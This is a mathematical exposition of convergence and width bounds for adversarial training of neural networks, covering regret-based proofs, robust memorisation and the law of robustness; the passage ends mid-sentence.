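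Training on the copies could still succeed. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The classical bound, which multiplies the loss by $1-\alpha\lambda_{\min}$ at each step, stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly. Their explanation, which extends the two-input case of the previous section, is that the label vector has only a very small component along the slow directions. Over most of the spectrum on CIFAR-10, the squared component of the label vector along an eigenvector shrank as the square of the eigenvalue. Perturbed copies of one example share its label, so the label vector has no component along the direction that separates two of them.

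A vanishing eigenvalue therefore breaks the proof, though training may still succeed. But Marreddy and Liu's result does not carry over to adversarial training as it stands, because they analyse fixed inputs, whereas an attack searches for inputs where the error is large.

### A training loss that jumps

At any single step there are only $n$ attacked inputs. If the balls do not touch, these inputs are at least $s-2\rho$ apart, and their Gram matrix may have a perfectly good smallest eigenvalue. The trouble is that the next step brings different inputs. Write $x_i'$ for the attacked version of $x_i$ and suppose for a moment that it moves smoothly during training. Then

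$$\frac{d}{dt}f(W,x_i')=\Big\langle\nabla_Wf(W,x_i'),\frac{dW}{dt}\Big\rangle+\Big\langle\nabla_xf(W,x_i'),\frac{dx_i'}{dt}\Big\rangle.$$

The Gram matrix controls the first term. The second term has no counterpart in clean training and can undo the first term's progress. Danskin's theorem rules this out only when the attack always returns the exact worst input and that input is unique.

The attacked inputs can also jump when the weights change only slightly. Suppose a function has a single weight, $f(w,x)=wx-x^3$, with one training example at $x=0$, label 1 and attack radius $\rho=1$. A one-step attack computes the slope at $x=0$, which is $w$, and moves the input by the full radius in the direction that lowers the output according to that slope. For $w=0.01$ it moves to $x'=-1$, where the output is 0.99 and the squared loss is almost zero. For $w=-0.01$ it moves to $x'=1$, where the output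 is $-1.01$ and the loss is about 2. The worst loss in the interval is close to 2 for both weights, so the robust loss hardly changes, while the loss used in adversarial training jumps from almost zero to about 2.

Du and colleagues could prove that the loss decreases exponentially because a large loss implied a large gradient, and a small gradient descent step was guaranteed to lower the loss. Gao and colleagues point out that neither property holds for a loss that can be discontinuous.

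### Regret instead of steady decrease

Gao and colleagues therefore borrow from online learning, the theory of repeated decisions against an opponent, instead of asking whether each step lowers the loss. In round $t$, a learner chooses weights $W_t$. An opponent then reveals a loss function $L_t$, which may depend on $W_t$ in any way. The learner incurs the loss $L_t(W_t)$ and takes a gradient step on $L_t$. The learner's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight, on the same loss functions.

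Adversarial training fits this description exactly. Let $x_i^{(t)}$ be the input that the attack returns for example $i$ when the weights are $W_t$, and set

$$L_t(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(W,x_i^{(t)}),y_i\big).$$

The function holds the attacked inputs fixed while $W$ varies, and at $W=W_t$ it equals $L_A(W_t)$, the loss under the training attack. Adversarial training ignores how these inputs depend on the weights. The online algorithm prescribes exactly this, although it would complicate a proof that the loss decreases steadily.

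Now compare with any other weights $W^*$. The attack computed its perturbations against $W_t$. For the network with weights $W^*$, they are merely some points in the balls, and none of them can cost this network more than the worst point in the same ball does. Hence

$$L_t(W^*)\le L_\rho(W^*)\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

This inequality requires only that the attack stay within the ball, so the attack may be weak, discontinuous or randomised. The robust loss of $W^*$ bounds the comparison network's loss in every round, even though the inputs change.

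It remains to bound the regret, and the standard way is to follow the distance to $W^*$. One gradient step changes it according to

$$\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2=\|W_t-W^*\|^2-2\alpha\langle\nabla L_t(W_t),W_t-W^*\rangle+\alpha^2\|\nabla L_t(W_t)\|^2.$$

If $L_t$ is convex, the inner product is at least $L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^*)$. So in every round in which the current network does clearly worse than $W^*$, the weights move closer to $W^*$. This cannot go on for ever, because the distance cannot fall below zero. Let $D$ be the initial distance and $G$ a bound on the length of the gradient. Adding up $T$ steps and using the inequality for $L_t(W^*)$ gives

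$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}L_A(W_t)\le L_\rho(W^*)+\frac{D^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2}.$$

With $\alpha=\varepsilon/G^2$ and $T=D^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$, the last two terms add up to $\varepsilon$.

The tie between two perturbations from the first section shows how this works when steady decrease fails. One perturbation had loss $w_1+2w_2$ and the other $w_1-2w_2$, up to a common constant, and the first gradient step raised the worse of the two from 0 to $3\alpha$. The attack now returns the other perturbation. The next step cancels the movement in $w_2$ and lowers $w_1$ again, which leaves the weights at $(-2\alpha,0)$ and both losses at $-2\alpha$. If training continues in the same way, the larger loss runs through

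$$0,\quad 3\alpha,\quad -2\alpha,\quad \alpha,\quad -4\alpha,\quad -\alpha,\quad -6\alpha,\ \dots$$

It goes up at every other step, and its running average nevertheless keeps falling in the long run.

### Convergence for deep networks, with a projection

A network's loss is not convex in the weights, so the regret bound does not apply directly. But close to the starting weights, a wide network is nearly a linear function of its weights, and a convex loss of a linear function is convex. The error of the linear approximation adds a term to the right side of the bound. In adversarial training, the approximation has to hold at every input that an attack could return, rather than only at the $n$ training inputs as in clean training.

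Gao and colleagues reduce nearby inputs to nearby weights. Suppose a layer with weight matrix $V$ receives the features $z$ of an input, and a perturbation changes them to $z'$. The matrix

$$\widetilde V=V+\frac{V(z'-z)z^\top}{\|z\|^2}$$

satisfies $\widetilde Vz=Vz'$. All later layers therefore behave as if the input had stayed put and the weights had changed by an amount proportional to the perturbation. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already shown that the gradient is stable under all small weight changes at a fixed input. Applied to $\widetilde V$, their result covers all inputs close to that one. A grid on the unit sphere with spacing $R/\sqrt m$ then takes care of the whole sphere. It has about $(\sqrt m/R)^d$ points, and the approximation fails near any one of them with probability at most $e^{-\Omega((mR)^{2/3}H)}$, where $H$ now stands for the number of trained hidden layers and no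 longer for the Gram matrix. The failure probabilities stay small in total if $m$ is at least of order $d^{3/2}$, up to logarithms.

Their main theorem concerns ReLU networks with $H$ trained hidden layers of width $m$. Inputs and perturbed inputs have unit length. The loss must be convex in the network's output, with a bounded and smoothly changing slope, as the logistic loss is. Gao and colleagues say that slight modifications would admit the squared loss. Let $B(R)$ be the set of weights in which no layer has moved further than $R/\sqrt m$ from its starting value. After every gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back onto $B(R)$. If $R$ is at least a constant and

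$$m\ \ge\ \text{const}\cdot\max\!\left(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\varepsilon^7},\ d^2\right),$$

then with a step size of order $\varepsilon/(mH^2)$ and a number of steps $T$ of order $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$, with high probability,

$$\min_{t\le T}L_A(W_t)\le\min_{W\in B(R)}L_\rho(W)+\varepsilon.$$

The large powers in the width requirement come from the linear approximation. Within $B(R)$ the loss departs from convexity by order $m^{-1/6}R^{4/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires a width of order $R^8H^{15}/\varepsilon^6$ times a power of $\log m$. The slightly higher powers in the theorem absorb the logarithm. The number of steps follows from the general formula $D^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ is of order $R/\sqrt m$ and $G$ is of order $H\sqrt m$. The width cancels, so a wider network does not need more steps.

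The number of examples $n$, the separation $s$ and the radius $\rho$ do not appear in these bounds. The linear approximation covers the whole sphere, so this part of the proof does not depend on where the examples lie or how far an attack may move them. The inequality would hold even for two examples with opposite labels whose balls share a point, a case that Gao and colleagues exclude throughout. It would be of little use there, because the logistic losses for the two labels at the shared point add up to at least $2\log2$ for any output, so the robust loss on the right could never fall below $(2\log2)/n$. The difficulty of the data affects the inequality only through that benchmark, the smallest robust loss available within $B(R)$.

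### Doing without the projection

Nobody projects the weights in practice, and Gao and colleagues conjecture that the projection is unnecessary. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. Its neurons start in pairs that differ only in the sign of their output weights, so the initial output is zero. The output is scaled by the usual factor $1/\sqrt m$, and $R$ now bounds the distance of all the weights together from their initial values. The same conclusion as before holds with a width of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, a step size $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon$ and about $\sqrt m/\alpha$ steps. At the smallest permitted width, the number of steps is again of order $R^2/\varepsilon^2$.

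The proof can omit the projection because the trained weights either stay within $3R$ of the start, where the regret bound applies, or meet the target before they leave that region. The comparison weights $W^*$ lie within $R$ of the start, so if the trained weights leave the region, their distance from $W^*$ has grown from at most $R$ to at least $2R$, and the squared distance has at least quadrupled. The departure from convexity can account for growth by a factor of at most about $e\approx2.72$ over the whole run. The rest must have come from rounds in which the network already did about as well as $W^*$, because otherwise the steps would have moved the weights towards $W^*$.

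Smoothness keeps the departure from convexity this small, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Zhang and colleagues found another way to prove convergence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The input weights and biases start as Gaussians of variance $1/m$, the output weights are $\pm m^{-1/3}$, and gradient descent changes only the input weights. Rescaling the input weights to standard Gaussians gives a factor of $m^{-5/6}$ in front of the output, between the $1/\sqrt m$ of the kernel proofs and the $1/m$ of the mean-field limit. The neurons still move less in wider networks, so this remains lazy training.

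At a fixed input, the difference between the network and its linear approximation has two sources. One is the output at the start, which the approximation leaves out. It is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs and has a typical size of $m^{-1/3}$. Zhang and colleagues tolerate a value of $m^{-1/6}$, which is $m^{1/6}$ times larger, and a sum of this kind gets that large only with probability $e^{-\Omega(m^{1/3})}$. The other source is the neurons that have switched on or off. If no neuron has moved further than $R/m^{2/3}$, at most about $Rm^{5/6}$ of them have switched. Each contributes an error of at most about $R/m$, so the total error is of order

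$$Rm^{5/6}\cdot\frac Rm=\frac{R^2}{m^{1/6}}.$$

To cover all inputs at once, they lay a grid with spacing $1/m$ over the permitted inputs. It has $e^{O(d\log m)}$ points, and the probability that the approximation fails at any of them is at most

$$e^{O(d\log m)}\cdot e^{-\Omega(m^{1/3})}.$$

This is tiny once $m$ exceeds $d^3$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs for clean training had failure probabilities that shrank much more slowly, which was enough with only $n$ inputs to cover. If the probability here were $e^{-(\log m)^2}$, for instance, $\log m$ would have to exceed a multiple of $d$, and the width would be exponential in the dimension. Zhang and colleagues needed the stronger estimate to keep the width polynomial.

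The network's output changes very little between grid points. Its linear approximation can jump, because each neuron's contribution switches on or off at a boundary fixed by the starting weights. But a change of $1/m$ in the input crosses the boundaries of only about $\sqrt m$ neurons, which changes the approximation by at most about $R/\sqrt m$.

Without a projection, something else has to keep the weights near the start. Zhang and colleagues simply add up the steps. The gradient for a single neuron is at most $m^{-1/3}$, so with $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon m^{-1/3}$ and $T$ of order $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, no neuron can travel further than about

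$$\frac{\alpha T}{m^{1/3}}=\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon\,m^{2/3}}.$$

The proof allows the weights to move a distance of $m^{-5/8}$. This power of $m$ differs from the one in the original distance, $R/m^{2/3}$, by only $1/24$, so the width must be at least of order $(R^2/\varepsilon)^{24}$. Keeping the error of the linear approximation below $\varepsilon$ within the original distance would require only the sixth power. Much of the required width therefore comes from a crude estimate of how far the weights move, which assumes that every step points in the same direction.

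The proof needs one more adjustment because adversarial training uses the gradient of the real network, while convexity holds for the linear approximation. The two gradients agree for every neuron that has not switched at any of the $n$ attacked inputs. At most about $nm^{7/8}$ neurons have switched, which is a small share of the $m$ neurons only if the width $m$ is well above $n^8$.

The resulting theorem holds for losses that are convex in the output and change no faster than the output does, such as the absolute error $|f-y|$. For a width polynomial in $n$, $d$, $R$ and $1/\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(m^{1/3})}$,

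$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TL_A(W_t)\le L_\rho(W^*)+\varepsilon$$

for every $W^*$ in which no neuron lies further than $R/m^{2/3}$ from its start. Gao and colleagues allow any set of permitted perturbations on the sphere, not only Euclidean balls.

| Theorem | Network | Projection | Width, up to constants | Steps | Bounded quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep | $H$ trained ReLU layers | yes | $\max(R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^7,\,d^2)$ | $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | smallest loss |
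| Gao and colleagues, shallow | one hidden layer, smooth activation | no | $R^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt m/\varepsilon$ | smallest loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | no | polynomial in $n$, $d$, $R$, $1/\varepsilon$ | $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ | average loss |

The three theorems scale the weights differently, but in each one $R$ is, up to constants and factors of depth, the largest change in the output that the permitted weight movement can produce. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, for example, each of the $m$ neurons can move by $R/m^{2/3}$ and has an output weight of size $m^{-1/3}$, so together they can change the output by at most $R$.

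### Weaker than the clean guarantee

In clean training with the squared loss, the number of steps grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so lowering the target $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies it by 3. In adversarial training, the number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the same change multiplies it by 10,000, even if $R$ does not have to grow.

The attack may not be the only reason for the slower rate. Ji and Telgarsky also use a comparison with fixed weights, but they prove that clean training succeeds in about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. They get this better rate because the slope of the logistic loss is small wherever the loss is small, so the term $\alpha G^2/2$ shrinks as training succeeds. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead bound the slope by a constant. The property Ji and Telgarsky use concerns one round at a time and holds equally at attacked inputs. If the comparison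 network has a robust loss close to zero, the same method should therefore give about $1/\varepsilon$ steps for adversarial training with the logistic loss. It would not give an exponential rate, because that rate came from the Gram matrix and the regret argument has no substitute for it.

A regret bound also does not limit the loss at the final weights, but it does limit the average loss over all steps, which is more informative than a limit on the minimum. Because losses are never negative, at least half of the steps have a loss at most twice the average, so weights from a randomly chosen step are usually acceptable.

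The inequality also bounds the trained network's loss under the training attack using the comparison network's loss under the worst possible attack. The comparison network must therefore withstand every attack, but the trained network is guaranteed to resist only the one used in training. If the training attack always came within some $\kappa$ of the worst loss, then $L_\rho(W_t)\le L_A(W_t)+\kappa$, and the theorems would also bound the robust loss, up to $\kappa$. But no one has proved such a bound for projected gradient descent on these networks. Gao and colleagues list as an open question whether low loss under the training attack implies low loss under a wider family of attacks.

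Finally, the guarantee is relative to the best network within distance $R$ of the start. In Du and colleagues' proof, a positive smallest eigenvalue ensured both that weights with zero loss exist near the start and that gradient descent reaches them. The regret argument establishes only the second part, with the best nearby network as the benchmark instead of zero loss. A larger $R$ can only improve this benchmark, but in the deep theorem, once the first term of the width bound dominates, doubling $R$ multiplies the required width by 512 and the number of steps by 4. If no network within distance $R$ is robust, the theorems still hold but guarantee almost nothing. Whether such a network exists, and how large $R$ must be to include it, depends on what networks near a random start can represent, not on gradient descent.

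## How large a robust network must be, and whether one lies near the starting weights

The regret bound requires a robust comparison network within distance $R$ of the starting weights. For clean training, the comparison network only has to fit the $n$ labels. Such a network is easy to find because, near the starting weights, fitting the labels amounts to solving $n$ linear equations. If the output starts at zero and $H$ is the Gram matrix of the starting gradients, the shortest weight change that solves these equations has squared length $y^\top H^{-1}y$. For labels $y$ between $-1$ and $1$, this is at most of order $n^3/s$, by the eigenvalue bound that Ji and Telgarsky quote. Robustness adds an equation for every input in every ball, and showing that a small weight change can solve infinitely many equations requires a different argument.

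### A robust function in the kernel's space

Gao and colleagues first assume that a solution exists at infinite width. Every kernel $K$ defines a space of functions, made up of sums $\sum_jc_jK(x_j,x)$ and their limits. For the NTK, these are the functions that an infinitely wide network can reach by a finite weight change. They assume that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the NTK's space contains a function that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the label $y_i$ on the whole ball around $x_i$, for every $i$.

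From this they derive a robust network of finite width. Up to a small error, the assumed function has the form

$$h(x)=\mathbb E_w\big[v(w)^\top x\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\big],\qquad \|v(w)\|\le B,$$

where $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. Ji and Telgarsky's margin condition for clean training uses an expression of the same kind. A network with $m$ random neurons can replace the expectation by an average. Moving each neuron by about $v(w_r)/\sqrt m$, with a sign that depends on its output weight, produces this average, and all the weights together move by at most about $B$. So $R$ is of order $B$, however wide the network is. The linear approximation is then wrong by at most order $B^2/\sqrt m$, so a width of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for a robust loss of $\varepsilon$ with probability 0.99.

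The assumption is mild. Many activation functions have universal kernels, whose function spaces can approximate any continuous function on the sphere to any accuracy. If balls with different labels do not touch, some continuous function equals the correct label on each ball, and the kernel's space contains a close approximation to that function. But universality gives no value for $R$, and both the width and the number of steps depend on $R$.

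Gao and colleagues compute a width in one case, a network with one hidden layer and the squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, as its activation function. It is

$$m=\Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\log\frac1\varepsilon\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the data and the permitted perturbations. The exponent comes from a mismatch between average and worst-case error. An earlier theorem by Bach bounds the mean squared error over the sphere, and the number of neurons it requires is inversely proportional to that error. An attack, however, looks for the worst input. If a function of bounded slope is wrong by $\varepsilon$ at one point, it is wrong by at least $\varepsilon/2$ on a patch whose radius is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The patch has an area of order $\varepsilon^{d-1}$, so it contributes only order $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ to the mean squared error. To rule out such a patch, the network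 has to push the mean squared error below that level. With ten input coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this already multiplies the width by $10^{11}$.

The constant $C$ can be enormous too. The proof needs a function with at least $k=(d+3)/2$ bounded derivatives to show that the kernel's space contains a suitable one, and the bound depends on the size of these derivatives. Suppose the function equals $1$ on one ball and $-1$ on another a distance $g$ away. By Taylor's theorem, its $k$-th derivative must reach about $2\,k!/g^k$ somewhere between them, which grows at least exponentially with $d$ when $g$ is below 1. Gao and colleagues offer the result only as qualitative guidance and believe that the $R$ needed in practice is smaller.

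### One polynomial bump for each training point

Zhang and colleagues remove $d$ from the exponent by constructing the robust function explicitly. Their inputs have unit length and a last coordinate fixed at $\tfrac12$, and their labels are numbers between $-1$ and $1$. For unit vectors, distance and inner product carry the same information, because $\langle u,v\rangle=1-\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2$. An input in the ball around $x_i$ therefore has an inner product of at least $1-\rho^2/2$ with $x_i$. An input in any other ball is at least $s-\rho$ away from $x_i$, so its inner product with $x_i$ is at most $1-(s-\rho)^2/2$. Between the two values there is a gap of

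$$\frac{(s-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{2}=\frac{s(s-2\rho)}{2}.$$

The separation $\gamma$ in their theorem is at most $s(s-2\rho)$, or twice the gap.

The ideal function of the inner product would be a step, equal to 1 above the gap and 0 below it. A polynomial cannot jump, but it can climb from near 0 to near 1 inside the gap, where no permitted input lies. Using a known polynomial approximation of the sign function, Zhang and colleagues find a polynomial $q$ of degree at most

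$$D=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\varepsilon}$$

that differs from the step by at most $\varepsilon/(3n)$ on both sides of the gap. (The result they cite has a further $1/\gamma$ inside the logarithm, which raises the degree slightly when $\gamma$ is small.) For 100 examples, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives a degree of about 259.

They then place one such bump at each training point:

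$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,q(\langle x_i,x\rangle).$$

Anywhere in the ball around $x_j$, the $j$-th term is within $\varepsilon/(3n)$ of $y_j$, and each of the other $n-1$ terms is at most $\varepsilon/(3n)$ in size, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon/3$. The argument does not involve the dimension, because each bump depends on the input only through a single inner product.

This construction requires every pair of training points to be well separated, even those with the same label. If two examples labelled 1 nearly coincided, their bumps would add up to 2. Gao and colleagues require only that balls with different labels be disjoint.

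### Imitating the bumps with random neurons

The next task is to produce $f^*$ by moving each neuron only slightly. Near the start, the network's output is approximately

$$\sum_{r=1}^ma_r\,\langle w_r-w_r(0),x\rangle\,\mathbf 1\{\text{neuron }r\text{ is active at }x\text{ at the start}\}.$$

The starting weights determine where each neuron is active, and the weight changes determine how much it contributes there. Since the last input coordinate is always $\tfrac12$, changing a neuron's weight on that coordinate by $\delta_r$ adds the constant $a_r\delta_r/2$ wherever the neuron is active and zero elsewhere. The network can therefore form any weighted sum of $m$ random on-off functions.

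A lemma by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang provides the weights. For every polynomial $\phi$ there is a bounded function $h$ such that

$$\mathbb E_{u,b}\big[\mathbf 1\{\langle u,x\rangle+b\ge0\}\,h(\langle x_i,u\rangle,b)\big]\approx\phi(\langle x_i,x\rangle)$$

for all unit vectors $x$ and $x_i$, where $u$ and $b$ are standard Gaussians. The on-off function with weights $u$ and bias $b$ thus gets a weight that depends on how $u$ is aligned with the training point. The bound on $h$, here called $B$ again, is a sum over the coefficients of $\phi$ in which the $j$-th coefficient counts with a factor that grows exponentially in $j$.

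Adding the $n$ bumps gives each neuron a target weight of at most $nB$. The output weights are $\pm m^{-1/3}$, so to contribute its share of an average over $m$ neurons, a neuron has to move by at most

$$\frac{2nB}{m\cdot m^{-1/3}}=\frac{2nB}{m^{2/3}}.$$

This has the form $R/m^{2/3}$ that the regret bound for this network allows, with $R=2nB$.

The exponent $1/\gamma$ in the theorem comes from the size of $B$. The coefficients of $q$ can be as large as order $2^{6D}/\gamma$. Since $D$ contains the logarithm of $n/\varepsilon$, the factor $2^{6D}$ is a power of $48n/\varepsilon$ with exponent about $100/\gamma$. The exponentially growing factors in $B$ contribute further powers of the same kind.

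A random sum of $m$ terms is close to its expectation at any one input, and a fine grid extends this to the whole sphere, much as in the proof of the regret bound. The result is an existence theorem. There are

$$M_0=\mathrm{poly}\big(d,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad R=\mathrm{poly}\big((n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}\big)$$

such that for every width $m\ge M_0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(m^{1/3})}$, some weights $W^*$ have robust loss at most $\varepsilon$ and no neuron further than $R/m^{2/3}$ from its start. Of the permitted loss, $\varepsilon/3$ goes to the polynomial and $\varepsilon/3$ to the random neurons. The rest covers the difference between the network and its linear approximation, which is of order $R^2/m^{1/6}$.

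This and the regret bound together give the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the training set has separation $\gamma>0$ and a ReLU network with one hidden layer has width at least some $\mathrm{poly}(d,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma})$. Then adversarial training brings the loss under the training attack down to $\varepsilon$ within on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps. For a fixed $\gamma$, the width and the number of steps are polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Random points of the permitted kind are about $\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$ apart when $d$ is large. With $\rho=1/20$, this allows a $\gamma$ of about 1.38, so separation is not an obstacle for such data.

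### Small perturbations and the missing return to the clean bound

The required width does not approach that of clean training as $\rho$ goes to zero. At $\rho=0$ the largest permitted $\gamma$ is $s^2$, so the width still contains $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/s^2}$, whereas the clean bounds are polynomial in $1/s$. If the closest training points are 0.1 apart, the exponent $1/\gamma$ is at least 100 even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this defect. They would like a width polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and suspect that this requires a better understanding of what overparameterised networks can represent.

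The construction requires a large network because it must do more than fit $n$ points. Even at $\rho=0$, the bump around $x_i$ has to be almost zero at every inner product below $1-s^2/2$, not just at the inner products of $x_i$ with the other $n-1$ training inputs. The linear equations of clean training do not impose this condition.

A better polynomial would reduce the required width. When $\rho=0$, $q$ has to equal 1 only at inner product 1. Among polynomials bounded by 1 on an interval, Chebyshev polynomials grow fastest outside it, and for small $s$ a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial of degree about $\tfrac1s\ln(6n/\varepsilon)$ suffices. The width needed to approximate a polynomial with random neurons grows exponentially with its degree, so the width would still contain a power of $n/\varepsilon$ with an exponent of order $1/s$.

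For extremely small radii, the exponential factor is an artefact of the proof. The weights that solve the clean equations lie close to the starting weights, and a rough estimate bounds the slope of the resulting network, as a function of its input, by a polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $1/s$. If $\rho$ is below $\varepsilon$ divided by this slope, moving an input within its ball changes the output by less than $\varepsilon$, so the clean fit is already robust at polynomial width. Such radii are too small to be of practical interest. For larger radii, it remains open whether the factor reflects a real difficulty.

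### Robust networks anywhere in weight space

Much smaller robust networks exist if their weights may lie anywhere. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, study deep ReLU networks whose attacker may change each input coordinate by up to $\rho$. They assume that inputs of different classes differ by at least $2\rho$ in some coordinate, and that $\rho$ is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between training inputs, measured in the same way. The probability that an input has label 1 must be a function with $\tau$ bounded derivatives, and it must differ from $\tfrac12$ by more than some $\zeta>0$ everywhere. Their theorem concerns the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf)$. It shows that infinitely many networks attain the minimum robust training loss with

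$$O\big(\zeta^{-d/\tau}\log(1/\zeta)+n\big)$$

non-zero parameters and a depth of order $\log(1/\zeta)$.

The first term covers the parameters used to approximate the true class probabilities, and the $n$ covers those used to fit individual training examples, including mislabelled ones. If $\tau$ is about as large as $d$, the first term does not grow with the dimension, and a number of parameters proportional to $n$ is enough. Without such smoothness, the number becomes enormous. For colour images with 3,072 values and $\zeta=0.1$, the factor $\zeta^{-d/\tau}$ is 10 when $\tau=3072$ and $10^{3072}$ when $\tau=1$. The theorem does not specify its constants or how they depend on $d$.

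*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) makes no assumption about how the labels arise. It proves that a width logarithmic in $n$ is necessary and sufficient to fit any data set robustly at a radius that does not shrink as $n$ grows, whereas a constant width is enough for clean fitting. Networks this narrow must be deep because the number of parameters still has to grow with the data.

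| Result | Network | Main condition | Sufficient size | Where the weights lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | one hidden layer, squared ReLU | balls with different labels are disjoint | width $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$, up to a logarithm and a data-dependent constant | near the start |
| Zhang and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | separation $\gamma>0$ | width $\mathrm{poly}(d,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma})$ | near the start |
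| Shi and colleagues | deep ReLU | smooth class probabilities, small $\rho$ | $\zeta^{-d/\tau}\log(1/\zeta)+n$ parameters, up to constants | anywhere |
| *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* | deep ReLU | radius independent of $n$ | width of order $\log n$ | anywhere |

The small networks show that robustness itself does not require the large widths in the upper half of the table. But they do not help the convergence proofs, because the linear approximation holds only near the starting weights and nobody has shown that gradient descent reaches the distant weights these networks use.

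### A lower bound from counting labellings

Gao and colleagues use the VC dimension to study how few parameters could be enough for robust fitting. The VC dimension, a standard measure of the capacity of a class of classifiers, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If a class can robustly fit any labels on any $n$ points more than $2\rho$ apart, then its VC dimension is at least of order $nd$.

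The proof turns robustness at $n$ points into freedom at about $nd/2$ points. For even $n$, take $n/2$ centres $c_i$ on a line, $6\rho$ apart. Around each centre place a tiny cluster of $d$ points, $c_i+\eta e_j$, where $e_j$ is the unit vector along coordinate $j$ and $\eta$ is much smaller than $\rho$. Now give all the points arbitrary labels $y_{ij}=\pm1$. Within a cluster, the hyperplane

$$\sum_{j=1}^dy_{ij}\,(x-c_i)_j=0$$

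separates the positive points from the negative ones, because at the $j$-th point the left side equals $\eta\,y_{ij}$.

The surface of a ball of radius $\rho$ is almost flat at the scale of such a small cluster. We can therefore place a ball on each side of the hyperplane so that one contains all the cluster's positive points and the other contains all its negative points. Doing this for all $n/2$ clusters gives $n$ disjoint balls. By assumption, the class contains a classifier that assigns the desired label to every point in each ball, so it labels all $nd/2$ cluster points correctly. Since the labels were arbitrary, the VC dimension is at least $nd/2$.

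Clean fitting requires far less capacity. Gao and colleagues cite a four-layer network with $O(n)$ parameters that can fit any $n$ points, and its VC dimension is only $O(n\log n)$. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with $N$ parameters is at most of order $N\log N$ times the number of layers. At fixed depth, robust fitting therefore requires at least order $nd$ parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. A network with one hidden layer has about $md$ parameters, so the lower bound on its width is only of order $n/\log(nd)$. The width that Zhang and colleagues prove sufficient is far larger. At $\gamma=1$, their $R$ contains $n/\varepsilon$ to a power of about 100 or more. Keeping the linear approximation accurate requires a width of at least order $R^{12}$, so the width is a power of $n/\varepsilon$ with an exponent above 1,000.

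However, the two bounds apply to different data. In Gao and colleagues' proof, the two balls at a cluster almost touch, so $\gamma$ is close to zero, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues then gives no useful width. The cluster points in the lower-bound proof lie $\eta/\sqrt d$ from the hyperplane, and the surface of a ball curves away from the hyperplane by up to about $\eta^2/(2\rho)$ over the width of the cluster. By a rough calculation, the best choice of $\eta$ leaves room for a gap of about $\rho/d$ between the balls, and with wider gaps the argument no longer gives the $nd$ bound. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) accordingly studies parameter counts as a function of the radius divided by the largest radius at which balls with different labels remain disjoint. A ratio of 0 means clean fitting, and near 1 the balls almost touch.

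### The law of robustness

The VC bound assumes a class that can handle every well-separated data set. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound for a random data set instead. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

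- The functions have $N$ adjustable parameters, of size at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and depend on them smoothly enough.
- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for a constant $c$.
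- The labels contain noise. Their average variance given the input, $\sigma^2$, is positive.

Then, with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2-\Delta$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \text{const}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ noisy labels takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about $nd$.

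Isoperimetry holds, for example, for the uniform distribution on a sphere. In 1,000 dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 stays within about 0.1 of its average on nearly the whole unit sphere. It can hardly take the value $1$ on half of the inputs and $-1$ on the other half. This is the core of the proof. Suppose that the labels are coin flips. For a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, either the inputs where it equals $1$ or those where it equals $-1$ have a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. It therefore fits all $n$ labels with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent. A class with $N$ bounded parameters contains roughly $e^{N}$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits is at most

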